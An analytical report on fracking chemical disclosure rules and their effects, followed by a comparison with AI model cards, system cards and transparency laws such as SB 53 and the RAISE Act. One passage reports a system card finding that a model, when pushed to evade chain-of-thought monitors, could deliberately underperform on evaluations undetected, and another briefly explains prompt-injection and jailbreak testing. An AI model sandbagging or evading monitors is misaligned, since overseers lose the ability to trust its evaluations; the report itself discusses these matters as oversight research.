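In May 2012, a month after Pennsylvania's disclosure rule took effect, SkyTruth published a post about a Chesapeake well in Beaver County. It used the well's disclosure form to point out that the nearest house was about 300 feet away. Chemicals made up only 0.52% of the fluid, but that came to 133 tons.

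To measure pressure more systematically, the researchers collected 3,193 local newspaper articles on fracking and the environment, reports of protests, and the number of volunteers at local environmental groups. All three rose only after the rules took effect, although the increase in protests was significant only at the 10% level. This timing makes it less likely that states adopted the rules in response to growing protest.

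Salt levels also fell further where pressure was likely to be greater.

| Places with | Fall in salt there | Fall elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A local newspaper | 17% | 9% |
| A local environmental group | 13% | 9% |
| More news coverage of fracking after the rule | 20% | 6% |
| More volunteers after the rule | 30% | 9% |
| More wells owned by publicly traded companies | 13% | 6% |

The differences for newspapers and environmental groups are only weakly significant, but the other three are clearer. Spills followed the same pattern, falling in places with a newspaper or an environmental group but not in places without one. This pattern is better evidence than the overall drop in spills because it compares places within the same months, so it doesn't depend on those few weeks in 2012.

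None of this proves that pressure caused the improvement. Places with a newspaper differ from places without one in many ways, including wealth and how closely officials pay attention. The volunteer count also includes people at nonprofits with words such as "creek" or "watershed" in their names, some of whom may have been protecting streams directly rather than campaigning against fracking. Still, public pressure explains why publicly traded companies, which have more reputation to lose, would improve more than private ones.

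### Households bought more bottled water

Residents could also protect themselves. Anson Jiang and Baohua Xin used store-scanner data from 2006 to 2019 to compare purchases in counties with and without fracking. Chicago Booth's *When Fracking Chemicals Are Disclosed, Consumers Take Note* reports that bottled-water consumption rose an average of 13% in fracking counties after disclosure became mandatory. Purchases rose among people over 65 and families with children under five, and in places where local news organizations had investigated fracking chemicals.

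Jiang and Xin conclude that people had probably underestimated their exposure before the rules. But bottled-water sales measure worry rather than contamination, and they rose while, on Bonetti's evidence, streams were getting cleaner. The two findings could both be right if people learned from the forms about a risk that was already there, but some households may have spent money to avoid a risk they didn't face. Fracking workers also bought more bottled water than average. The researchers took this as a sign that the workers knew the dangers, though crews at remote sites might buy it anyway.

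Bottled-water purchases rose most where companies fully disclosed highly toxic chemicals, and by about the same amount where companies withheld ingredients as trade secrets. People may have found the word "proprietary" as alarming as the name of a toxic chemical, or they may have been reacting to something else on the form.

### Was it the chemical list?

The forms also identify each well's operator and location. SkyTruth's post would have been much less effective without the detail that the well was 300 feet from a house. When Bonetti and colleagues list what the rules changed, they put easier access to this information first, ahead of the chemicals.

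Several of their results suggest that the details of the chemical list mattered little for water. The salts come from the rock, so a cleaner recipe wouldn't remove them from wastewater. Salt levels fell by similar amounts whether or not companies had greatly changed the share of hazardous chemicals in their fluid. States that made trade secrets harder to claim saw a larger fall, 12% against 6%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The speed of disclosure seemed to matter more, as salt levels fell by about 14% in states with short filing deadlines and by less than 2% in the others.

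Much of the information about wells was already public. Companies file completion reports with their states, giving the location and date of each well. According to the paper, nine of the 16 states had put these reports online before requiring chemical disclosure, and the researchers found little evidence that doing so affected the water. If publishing locations alone had been enough, the reports should have had more effect, though they were technical documents that few people read.

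The most likely explanation is that a list of unfamiliar chemicals gave people a reason to care about a well, and people could see from the operator's name and the well's location whom to blame. If so, a form could create pressure even with a quarter of its ingredients missing. That is encouraging for anyone who wants quick results from an imperfect registry, but doctors and hydrologists still need the missing names. The water study also can't settle how detailed a disclosure rule should be, because no state required the well's location and operator on FracFocus without the chemicals.

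### Fewer hazardous chemicals, at least on the forms

Companies could also respond by changing their fracking fluid. Bonetti and colleagues found that operators reported a smaller share of hazardous chemicals once disclosure became mandatory. They say the economist T. Robert Fetter reached a similar result in a 2022 study, *Fracking, toxics, and disclosure*.

Both studies had to rely on voluntary forms for the period before the rules. This could make the improvement look too small, since companies using the most toxic fluids had the least reason to volunteer. But the improvement could also look too large, because a company can lower its reported share of hazardous chemicals either by switching to safer ones or by marking the hazardous ones as secret, and the two look the same in the data.

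Reporting errors may also explain part of the fall in hazardous chemicals. In Bonetti's data, the estimated fall was about one percentage point of the fluid, as large as the average hazardous share over the whole period. The median share was 0.15%, so a small number of very high values probably had a big influence. EPA had found some impossible concentrations in the early forms, and if later forms had fewer such errors, that would look like a move to safer chemicals. Some companies probably did switch, but we can't tell from this evidence how many.

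### Competitors read the forms too

*Learning by Viewing?* (Fetter, Steck and colleagues, 2021) examined the question suppliers cared about most, whether rivals could learn anything useful from the forms. It covered 4,862 wells in Pennsylvania, where an accident of regulation made a good test possible.

From February 2011, Pennsylvania required companies to report their chemicals to the state, but others could not easily see the reports. A visitor had to make an appointment three or four weeks ahead and could read about 25 documents a day. Online copies often appeared more than 18 months late. In April 2012 the state switched to FracFocus, which let competitors read one another's recipes. The researchers obtained the earlier reports through records requests and other means, and their assistants spent about 1,800 hours typing up the data.

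They then scored how similar each pair of wells was, from 0 to 1. If the chemicals that two wells have in common make up 80% of one recipe and 50% of the other, the score is the product of those shares (0.4) divided by their sum minus the product (1.3 − 0.4 = 0.9), or about 0.44.

Fracking recipes became more alike after disclosure became mandatory. Wells whose recipes resembled those of the most productive companies produced more gas per foot in their first six months, but only if the copied recipe had been publicly visible. This held only within the same part of the state. Shale in northeastern Pennsylvania is harder than in the southwest, so a recipe was more useful to a competitor who knew where it had worked. Disclosing a well's location therefore helped competitors as well as neighbors.

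Companies experimented less after disclosure became mandatory, and the drop was largest among the most productive companies, which rivals copied most. Fetter and colleagues counted a well as an experiment if its recipe was far from any cluster of earlier recipes. Some decline in experimentation is normal as a technology matures, but that would not obviously cause the largest drop among the most productive companies. The researchers did not try to calculate whether the gain from copying outweighed the loss of new ideas.

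This is better evidence for the industry's objection than anything Halliburton offered the task force, because it comes from actual wells and the copying happened even though companies could claim trade secrets. But it concerns operators copying one another's whole mixtures, rather than suppliers copying a single additive. The systems approach, which hides each additive's recipe, would not necessarily stop operators from copying mixtures, because the form still lists every disclosed chemical in the fluid and its concentration.

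Fetter and colleagues point out that filing with a regulator alone could achieve many of the benefits of disclosure. Pennsylvania's arrangement before April 2012 came close to that, and it gave little information to rivals, neighbors or reporters. If public pressure cleaned up the water, a state can't keep the forms from competitors without losing much of the benefit. Delaying publication might protect new recipes for a while, but the larger improvements in states with short deadlines suggest that a delay would also reduce the benefit.

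### Measurements that companies did not control

The water study was possible because federal agencies, Pennsylvania's environment department, a river commission and a research network had collected readings for their own purposes. Operators had no control over where or how often these groups tested the water. Companies can more easily shape the records they write themselves. *Strategic Reporting and the Effects of Water Use in Hydraulic Fracturing* argues that Texas operators have an incentive to leave fewer records of their water use, especially where water is scarce.

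The readings also went back to 2006, several years before the first rule. Researchers can't reconstruct a baseline like that afterwards. A similar study of AI disclosure rules would need some measure of harm or careless practice that doesn't come from developers, with records starting before the rules took effect.

Even the water data were sparse in places. The median watershed had 34 chloride readings in almost 14 years, and the median for bromide was 12. Texas had 42% of the wells in the study but only 3% of the readings, so the study provides little evidence about the state with the most fracking. The study excluded California because it had no water readings from the watersheds where the state's wells were.

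Monitoring may also affect what companies write on the forms. Jiang's *Comply or Explain* (2024) found that non-innovative companies withheld more chemical information when nobody was monitoring nearby. Those companies presumably had fewer real secrets to protect, so Jiang reads this as a sign that some used the trade-secret exemption strategically. Readers can't tell this from the forms alone, because legitimate and strategic claims are both marked "proprietary".

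## Colorado's law against secret ingredients

Companies in Colorado can still write "proprietary" on a FracFocus form. But since July 31, 2023, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 22-1348* (2022) has also required them to give the state the name and CAS number of every ingredient, and required the state to publish them. In the bill's preamble, legislators blamed the gaps in earlier disclosures on trade-secret claims and on operators who often didn't know what was in the products they used.

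### Suppliers report first

The law therefore starts with the supplier. A company that sells a chemical product for use underground must register it with the Energy and Carbon Management Commission (ECMC), the state's oil and gas regulator, at least 30 days before the first sale, and must list every ingredient. A manufacturer that won't tell the seller what is in a product must tell ECMC directly. The operator then has 120 days from the start of work to report which products it used and how much of each.

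ECMC combines the two sets of filings. The public list for each site gives the ingredients alphabetically, with their CAS numbers, but omits product names and amounts. Formulas remain trade secrets. Horwitt (2025), in *Oil & Gas Chemicals Still Secret in Colorado*, compares this to a food label, which gives the ingredients but not the recipe.

The layout resembles the systems approach, which FracFocus made its default in 2016. Operators could use that form and still withhold ingredients, and most did. Colorado's law kept products and ingredients separate but removed the option to withhold, much as California had done for fracking chemicals in 2015.

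Recipes would be better protected if the state list were the only disclosure, but each job also has a FracFocus form. Suppose a form in the traditional layout names every ingredient except one, which is in a friction reducer. If the state list for that site has exactly one chemical that the form doesn't name, a competitor can guess that it is the missing ingredient and read its maximum concentration from the form. Guessing is much harder when the form has many gaps and the list has many extra chemicals.

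Researchers have a different problem with the state list, which doesn't give amounts. They can count the sites where companies used a chemical but can't work out how many pounds went underground.

Operators now pick each product from those that suppliers have already registered, instead of typing in the ingredients themselves, according to ECMC's guide for companies, *Chemical Disclosure*. This should prevent most of the misspellings and false CAS numbers that Open-FF has to repair in FracFocus data. But if a supplier registers a wrong ingredient, the error spreads to every site where an operator reports that product. A late supplier can also delay the operator's filing, since the operator can't pick a product until it is registered.

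The law also deals with the disappearing entries that made FracFocus hard to trust. ECMC must date every list and update, and keep old versions visible. The public must be able to search the lists by chemical, operator, county or date, and to download them. ECMC's *Search of Chemical Disclosures* also accepts a well's number but returns the list for the whole location, which may have a dozen or more wells.

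### Telling the neighbors

Operators must send the list to residents, landowners and schools within half a mile of the well site. They must also send it to local police and fire departments, and to some public water systems, including any with a river intake up to 15 miles downstream.

The list can arrive long after the work is over. The operator has 120 days to file, ECMC has 30 days to produce the list, and the operator has another 30 days to pass it on, for a total of 180 days. In its guide, ECMC promises the list within one business day, which would cut the total to about 150 days.

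That does not help a firefighter at a burning well pad, but ECMC, Colorado's regulator, should have the ingredients of every product on file before a crew uses it. After the Monroe County fire in Ohio, EPA waited five days to learn what was in one additive. In a similar fire in Colorado, ECMC could look up the additive by name if the supplier had registered it.

### A late start

The legislature set aside $61,500 for the information technology, far less than the $527,000 that FracFocus cost to run in 2011. ECMC's *2025 Annual Report of Chemical Disclosures in Downhole Oil and Gas Production* (2025) dates the reporting database to 2024, though the law had called for the first public lists as early as December 28, 2023.

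ECMC published nothing until September 2024. Horwitt notes that it began publishing after the Colorado chapter of Physicians for Social Responsibility filed a public-records request that month. The chapter wrote again in January 2025 to ask why so many lists were missing. ECMC replied in March that some companies had not complied and that it was already contacting them.

Horwitt, a lawyer at the FracTracker Alliance, wrote the May 2025 report for the physicians' group, its Colorado chapter, the Colorado Sierra Club and FracTracker. Gary Allison of Open-FF did the data analysis. He used the fracking dates on FracFocus forms to identify 1,114 wells whose chemicals should have been on the state's website by May 1, and found lists for 439 of them, or 39%. Twenty of the 31 operators had no lists there. Chevron and its subsidiaries PDC Energy and Noble Energy ran 377 of the 675 wells without lists.

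The 39% measures what the state had published, and operators may have filed more. ECMC said it had received disclosures from 21 operators by March 10, but a week later its website showed disclosures from only nine. Horwitt estimated that operators could owe at least $37 million in fines, at $200 per well per day, but only if they were responsible for the whole delay.

### From 39% to 97%

Compliance rose quickly over the next four months.

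| Date in 2025 | Compliance | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| May 1 | 39% | ECMC had begun contacting companies |
| Mid-May | about 55% | The groups had not yet published their report |
| June 7 | 89% | The report had been out since May 20 |
| Early September | about 97% | ECMC had sent warning letters |

The two middle figures are less certain than the others because they come from Citizen Portal's *ECMC issues warning letters, NOAVs as chemical-disclosure compliance rises after report* (2025), an AI-written summary of a July 9 commission meeting. ECMC may also have counted differently from Allison, which would account for part of the rise between May 1 and mid-May.

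If the figures are roughly right, publication of the report can't explain the first rise, and the warning letters can't explain the second. The jump to 89% came within three weeks of publication, and ECMC staff said they met with operators after the report came out. The report probably sped up work the agency had already started. The same groups had also been pressing ECMC since the previous September, so they may deserve some credit for the earlier progress too, though nobody can say how fast compliance would have risen without them.

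Shortly after the report, ECMC spokesperson Kristin Kemp told Colorado Politics (2025) that the change in the state's energy rules "can't happen overnight". On July 8 the agency sent nine warning letters with a ten-day deadline, according to Citizen Portal. *Oil and Gas Companies in Colorado Used Banned Toxic Chemicals, Part Two* (Oldham, 2025) reports more than a dozen letters that month and says most cases closed once the companies filed. ECMC director Julie Murphy gave the 97% figure at a public meeting on September 3.

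That figure appears to reflect whether operators filed a list, and a filed list can still be incomplete. For each of the 44 well pads with a state list in May, Allison found at least one chemical named on FracFocus but missing from the state's list. Some of these discrepancies could be mistakes on the FracFocus forms, but probably not all of them are.

Horwitt's example of hidden trade secrets is less convincing. FracFocus forms for the 15-well Arnold pad in Weld County gave only generic names for 12 ingredients, which together weighed about two million pounds. The state's list had just two chemicals that the forms didn't name, so Horwitt concluded that others were missing. But a form may name an ingredient in one product and keep it secret in another. An acrylamide copolymer and a hydrotreated distillate made up 93% of the weight of the secret ingredients, and both belong to chemical families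 that appear throughout Colorado's lists.

Allison could make these comparisons only because two registries covered the same wells. Filing twice burdens operators, but it gave outsiders a count of the wells that should have had lists and a second version of each list. Comparing the registries can't reveal a chemical that an operator left out of both.

The state's own totals also need checking. ECMC's annual report lists water as an ingredient in 2,305 wells for 2023, while Allison found only 1,114 wells fracked under the law through early December 2024. ECMC probably counted a well once for each product that contained water. If so, its totals for other chemicals found in several products, such as methanol, are also too high.

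### What the filings revealed

On one Weld County pad, the state list had 30 chemicals that did not appear on FracFocus. On some pads, the chemicals missing from FracFocus included formaldehyde, naphthalene and acrylamide. Oldham also found quaternary ammonium compounds, a group that includes many disinfectants, at 59 locations over 15 months. Tracey Woodruff, who studies reproductive health at the University of California, San Francisco, said she was "really shocked" because these compounds are quite toxic to reproduction and development.

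Some filings named chemicals that Colorado had banned from fracking fluid in January 2021. *Oil and Gas Companies in Colorado Used Banned Toxic Chemicals, Part One* (Oldham, 2025) reports that ECMC sent notices of alleged violation to ten companies. The chemicals included 1,4-dioxane, which can cause cancer, and the solvent 2-butoxyethanol. ECMC told the companies to audit the fluids they had used since the ban began, analyze any harm to public health, and explain how they would prevent further use.

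Oldham asked all ten for a response:

- Ausco Petroleum, Verdad Resources, Bison IV and Petro Operating said they had listed the chemicals by mistake.
- PDC Energy said it had used no prohibited chemicals.
- Kerr-McGee said it had discovered the use itself, stopped the operation and reported it to the state.
- Laramie Energy said its chemical was a possible contaminant from a chemical process, not something added.
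- GMT Exploration, Extraction Oil & Gas and Fulcrum Energy didn't reply.

Companies and regulators agreed that a third banned substance, the dye FD&C Blue No. 1, was listed by mistake. Laramie's explanation is plausible if its chemical was 1,4-dioxane, which forms as a by-product when manufacturers make ethoxylated alcohols, a common ingredient in fracking fluid. But a company that had used a banned chemical would also have reason to call the entry a mistake. The supplier's batch records or a stored sample of the product could help show whether it was one.

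Even so, the notices are the law's clearest practical result so far. ECMC based them on ingredients in the new filings. Under the old system, a company could have listed a banned solvent only as "proprietary", and the regulator would have had no reason to ask about it.

### Few consequences so far

House Bill 22-1348 sets no penalties of its own. Colorado's general oil and gas rules allow fines from $200 to $15,000 per violation per day, and ECMC can refuse new drilling permits to an operator with a knowing and willful pattern of violations.

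ECMC's *2025 Annual Violations and Penalties Report* (2026) covers 54 enforcement orders, none of which cites the disclosure law or the rule on banned additives. It also lists notices dated July 9 and September 15 to at least nine of Oldham's ten companies. It doesn't give their reasons, but the names and dates fit. All nine were still open on December 31, with no penalty. This is weak evidence of leniency, because 72 of the 77 notices ECMC issued that year were still open. It isn't clear whether any of the nine has led to a penalty in 2026, or whether legislators have amended the law since it passed.

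### Does the law cover drilling?

Before a well can be fractured, a crew has to drill it, which requires other chemicals, for example to lubricate the bit. The drill passes through aquifers before any casing separates the hole from the groundwater. Ohio and West Virginia require companies to disclose drilling chemicals, and records there include substances that Colorado bans.

ECMC has collected disclosures only for fracking chemicals. The law applies to "downhole operations", defined as "oil and gas production operations that are conducted underground". In the opinion piece *Despite new law, Colorado oil and gas companies still get away with*, Young quotes Kemp's explanation that production "generally begins after a well is drilled and completed".

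Fracking is itself part of completing a well, so if production operations began only after completion, as this reading holds, the law wouldn't cover fracking, and it plainly does. The preamble also refers to chemicals that operators use "during the drilling and stimulation" of wells. The detailed definitions of additives and fluids mention only fracking, which supports ECMC's position. But the law's term "chemical product" covers any product for use in downhole operations, with fracking fluid as one example, so the text seems to favor the broader reading.

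Representative Meg Froelich, who co-sponsored the law, told Young's news outlet that the law covers drilling fluids and that the legislature might need to pass another bill to clarify this. Kemp told Oldham that ECMC was discussing the costs and benefits of a wider requirement.

### Should the state test the water that comes back?

After fracking, some of the fluid returns to the surface. Ramesh Bhatt of the Colorado Sierra Club wants ECMC to test it and compare the results with what operators reported. Doctors and researchers particularly want tests for PFAS, which Colorado has banned from these wells. The state currently relies on a written declaration that a product contains no intentionally added PFAS. Kemp said ECMC would consider whether testing was necessary.

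In June 2026, ECMC approved about $2 million in penalties against Colorado's three largest oil and gas companies over false filings, according to *Colorado approves penalties against oil and gas operators in data falsification scandal* (Brasch, 2026). Regulators had confirmed nearly two years earlier that a handful of operators had falsified information about hundreds of spills and well sites. DeSmog's *Colorado Cut $11.4 Million in Penalties for Oil Firms Submitting Fake Cleanup* (2026) puts the amount at less than 15% of the penalties originally proposed. The case wasn't about chemical lists, but it weakens the argument for relying on companies' signed statements.

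Tests would catch some omissions but couldn't verify a whole list. Some ingredients break down underground or stay in the rock, so failing to find a chemical in the returned water doesn't prove that the operator never used it. A laboratory also needs a method for each chemical. After the Ohio fire, EPA found no approved standard method for tributyl tetradecyl phosphonium chloride, which ECMC's report lists in 56 Colorado wells for 2023. Finding PFAS wouldn't prove a declaration false, because the declaration covers only what companies add on purpose. ECMC would still have to trace the contamination through the operator's products, but it could at least use the suppliers' registrations to identify which products to test.

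## Model cards and system cards, from custom to legal duty

Model cards began as a voluntary practice, much as FracFocus did. The 2019 proposal by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues suggested nine sections, but no one could require developers to fill them in. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, later gave models a page for a card. Researchers could then see what developers wrote when given a template they didn't have to complete.

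*What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analyzed about 32,000 of these cards. Developers most often filled in the section on training, and least often the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. Many cards therefore described a model's training but not how well it worked or where it failed. The study also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little documentation. Downloads of those models rose somewhat afterwards, which suggests that developers have a modest commercial reason to write a card.

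Some cards had headings with nothing under them. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 378 cards from the same site. For the average section, about 17% of cards had text that matched the heading, about 9% had the heading with no text, and most of the others left the section out.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports a more favorable result, with evaluation metrics on more than 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards. The two results may not conflict, because a card with a single benchmark score includes a metric but might have no real evaluation section. Fewer than 20% of the cards gave details on interpretability, or how far people can understand why a model produces its answers.

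### Inside one system card

The largest developers write much longer documents. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI published a system card of about 28,000 words for GPT-6 Astra, which it called the most capable model it had broadly released. The word count comes from Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns these documents into trading cards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven safety findings, some of them unfavorable. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's risk framework. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

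But OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor. Its monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there, and when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI would have left this out if it had written the card purely as marketing.

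OpenAI itself tested how Astra handles harmful requests. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads, it also worked with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks. In OpenAI's own prompt-injection tests, the defense's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

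That result probably overstates Astra's resistance somewhat, because OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train the model to resist such attacks and to test whether it did. The company took more care with jailbreaks, prompts that try to talk a model out of refusing. A separate attacker, which OpenAI had not used to produce training data, wrote half of the prompts in the company's fixed set of jailbreak tests.

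Scores are also hard to compare across cards. OpenAI warns that its tests, grading and policies change over time, and that the scores it now gives for older models may come from later versions of those models. A researcher who copied three years of scores into one table would partly be comparing different tests. FracFocus data has many errors, but a concentration of 0.01% of the fluid means the same thing on every form.

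The card's section on data and training has one sentence about the data. OpenAI trained Astra on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The term "diverse datasets" is as vague as "various chemicals" would be on a fracking form. The section doesn't name any sources or give the amount of data or computing power used.

### Cards that changed, came late or never came

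OpenAI added six dated entries to the Astra card's change log in September. It expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests and removed a chart to reduce confusion. It also corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had set up the original evaluation wrongly. Operators on FracFocus could replace a form without leaving a record like this. But the log doesn't give the old HealthBench scores, so a reader can't tell how wrong they were without a saved copy of the first version.

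Anthropic made a more important change to its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 11, 2026, two days after publishing it. The original card disclosed that Anthropic had limited Claude's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, and that users could not see when this happened. The passage survives in the Hacker News discussion thread *System Card* because a reader pasted it into a comment.

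Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in its changelog that the earlier version described the original safeguards. It also lists much smaller corrections, such as changing "Mythos" to "Fable" on some figures. A copy of the revised card, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, describes a safeguard that switches the user to an Opus model instead. Anthropic had apparently changed the safeguard as well as the text, and it recorded the change openly, but anyone who wants to know exactly what the company first told its customers still has to rely on a stranger's comment.

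Developers have published some cards late and others not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July but didn't publish a card until August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and never published a card for it, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

These cases don't show how common the problem is. Free Systems' index has 28 cards from nine developers, but an index of cards can't show which models never had one.

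### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the third edition, uses 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it.

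The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information themselves for the other six. The scores fell into three groups.

| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The top three companies sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions than ordinary chatbot users.

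The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Much of the rise in 2024 occurred because the researchers asked companies for reports instead of relying on what was already public. The companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

The drop in the average score in 2025 is also hard to interpret, because the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies such as xAI that scored poorly. Either change could lower the average even if no company had become more secretive. However, the scores of six returning companies fell by an average of 15.5 points, with Meta losing 29 and Mistral 37, so the added companies don't explain the whole decline. The rewritten indicators may explain some of the rest.

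They can't explain cases where a company stopped disclosing something. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported using 6 × 10²³ computing operations to train its model, and gave estimates of energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it gave none of these figures.

Companies disclose least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the models' effect on the economy. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may partly reflect memorization, so the missing figure casts some doubt on the capability scores that companies publish.

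A company earns the same point toward its total score for describing how it organizes its staff as for disclosing the size of its training data. The total therefore doesn't show how much the missing information matters, and neither does a count of fracking forms that withhold information.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, made part of this custom a legal duty when it took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. They must publish a framework describing how they manage safety and security.

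When a developer releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one, it must publish a transparency report. According to a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, every report must give:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces
- the intended uses and any general restrictions or conditions

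A large developer must add a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state whether outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

A system card can serve as the report, so companies that already published detailed cards had little to change. Much of the Astra card, including its tests of how the model treats teenagers, goes beyond the legal minimum. The law doesn't require the report to list data sources or training compute, though a separate California law covers training data.

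Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This is more than most states required of fracking companies, which could simply write "proprietary". But it falls short of substantiation, because developers don't have to submit their justification to an official who can reject it before publication.

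The rule also applies only to redactions. A developer can leave training compute out of its card without explaining why, because the law doesn't require developers to disclose it. On a FracFocus form, the word "proprietary" at least shows that an ingredient has been withheld.

A report can leave out much of the evidence it relies on even when nothing is redacted. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, covers an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. METR had no specific redactions to comment on, but it found that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including Anthropic's internal tests of AI research ability. Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, while an ordinary reader would have had only the report.

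SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing the law, describes its approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while giving government bodies power to check their claims. Some of the guide's contributors have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services, which helps administer the law.

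Rules for checking what companies disclose are less developed than rules requiring disclosure. SB 53 doesn't require an auditor to compare a model with its card. A bill proposed in December 2026 would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Anthropic could presumably withdraw that access, which it couldn't do with an auditor appointed under a law.

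### New York's weaker second draft

Governor Kathy Hochul first signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025. That version was stricter than California's law in some respects. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), large developers had to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. They also had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the audit, with appropriate redactions.

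Hochul had already agreed with lawmakers to replace the first version. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals that version and substitutes a new article, with a statement of intent that closely follows California's. None of its ten section headings mentions audits. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

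New York's amended RAISE Act still requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The amendment adopts California's $500 million revenue threshold and cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so damage to its reputation may matter more.

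New York has an institution that California lacks, a new office in its Department of Financial Services that will administer the act and can write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The attorney general can also enforce some of the duties, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. The new office's rules could fill gaps that legislators left, perhaps by setting a common format for reports.

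### What Europe keeps for the regulator

The European Union's AI Act places compulsory duties on developers of general-purpose AI, and the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to comply. A company that signs the Code's transparency chapter fills in a standard documentation form for each model, but the form isn't meant mainly for the public.

| Information | Public | Companies building on the model | AI Office |
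|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and acceptable uses | Developer's choice | Yes | On request |
| Training compute | Developer's choice | Not required | On request |
| Full safety report on the most capable models | Summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk | Not required | Yes |

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, must protect the trade secrets it receives. Developers who publish a summary of a safety report can remove sensitive commercial information. The Act separately requires a public summary of training data.

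A European official can therefore obtain facts that Californians can't, but a European citizen might see far less than the official. Similarly, most people couldn't get Pennsylvania's chemical reports before April 2012.

Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the Code scored slightly higher on the Transparency Index, mostly because they disclosed more about things like usage policies. This doesn't show that the Code made them more open, because companies chose whether to sign. Meta, which refused, also had other reasons for its low score. It had already begun in 2023 to withhold information such as the sources of Llama 2's training data.

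### A secret number that decides who must report

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Outsiders use it to estimate how fast AI is advancing and what it costs, but most companies keep it confidential. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates had typically been too high.

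California's law uses that same number as its threshold. If a Claude model falls below it, SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report, however capable the model is. Anthropic has published detailed system cards anyway, but anyone relying on the public estimates could have thought the law covered models that it didn't.

The comparison with the threshold seems fair, since SB 53 counts later training as well as the initial run. Anthropic's figure does too, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there had to guess which models were below the threshold. Without figures for individual models, neither the public nor a state official can independently check which ones the law covers.

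Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models. The company has recommended 10²⁵ instead since June, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). The EU already presumes that a model poses systemic risk at that level. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden competitors.

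A lower threshold would help for a while, but as efficiency improves, capable models could fall below that one too. The California Legislature anticipated part of this problem in *California SB 53* (2025), warning in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might eventually pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

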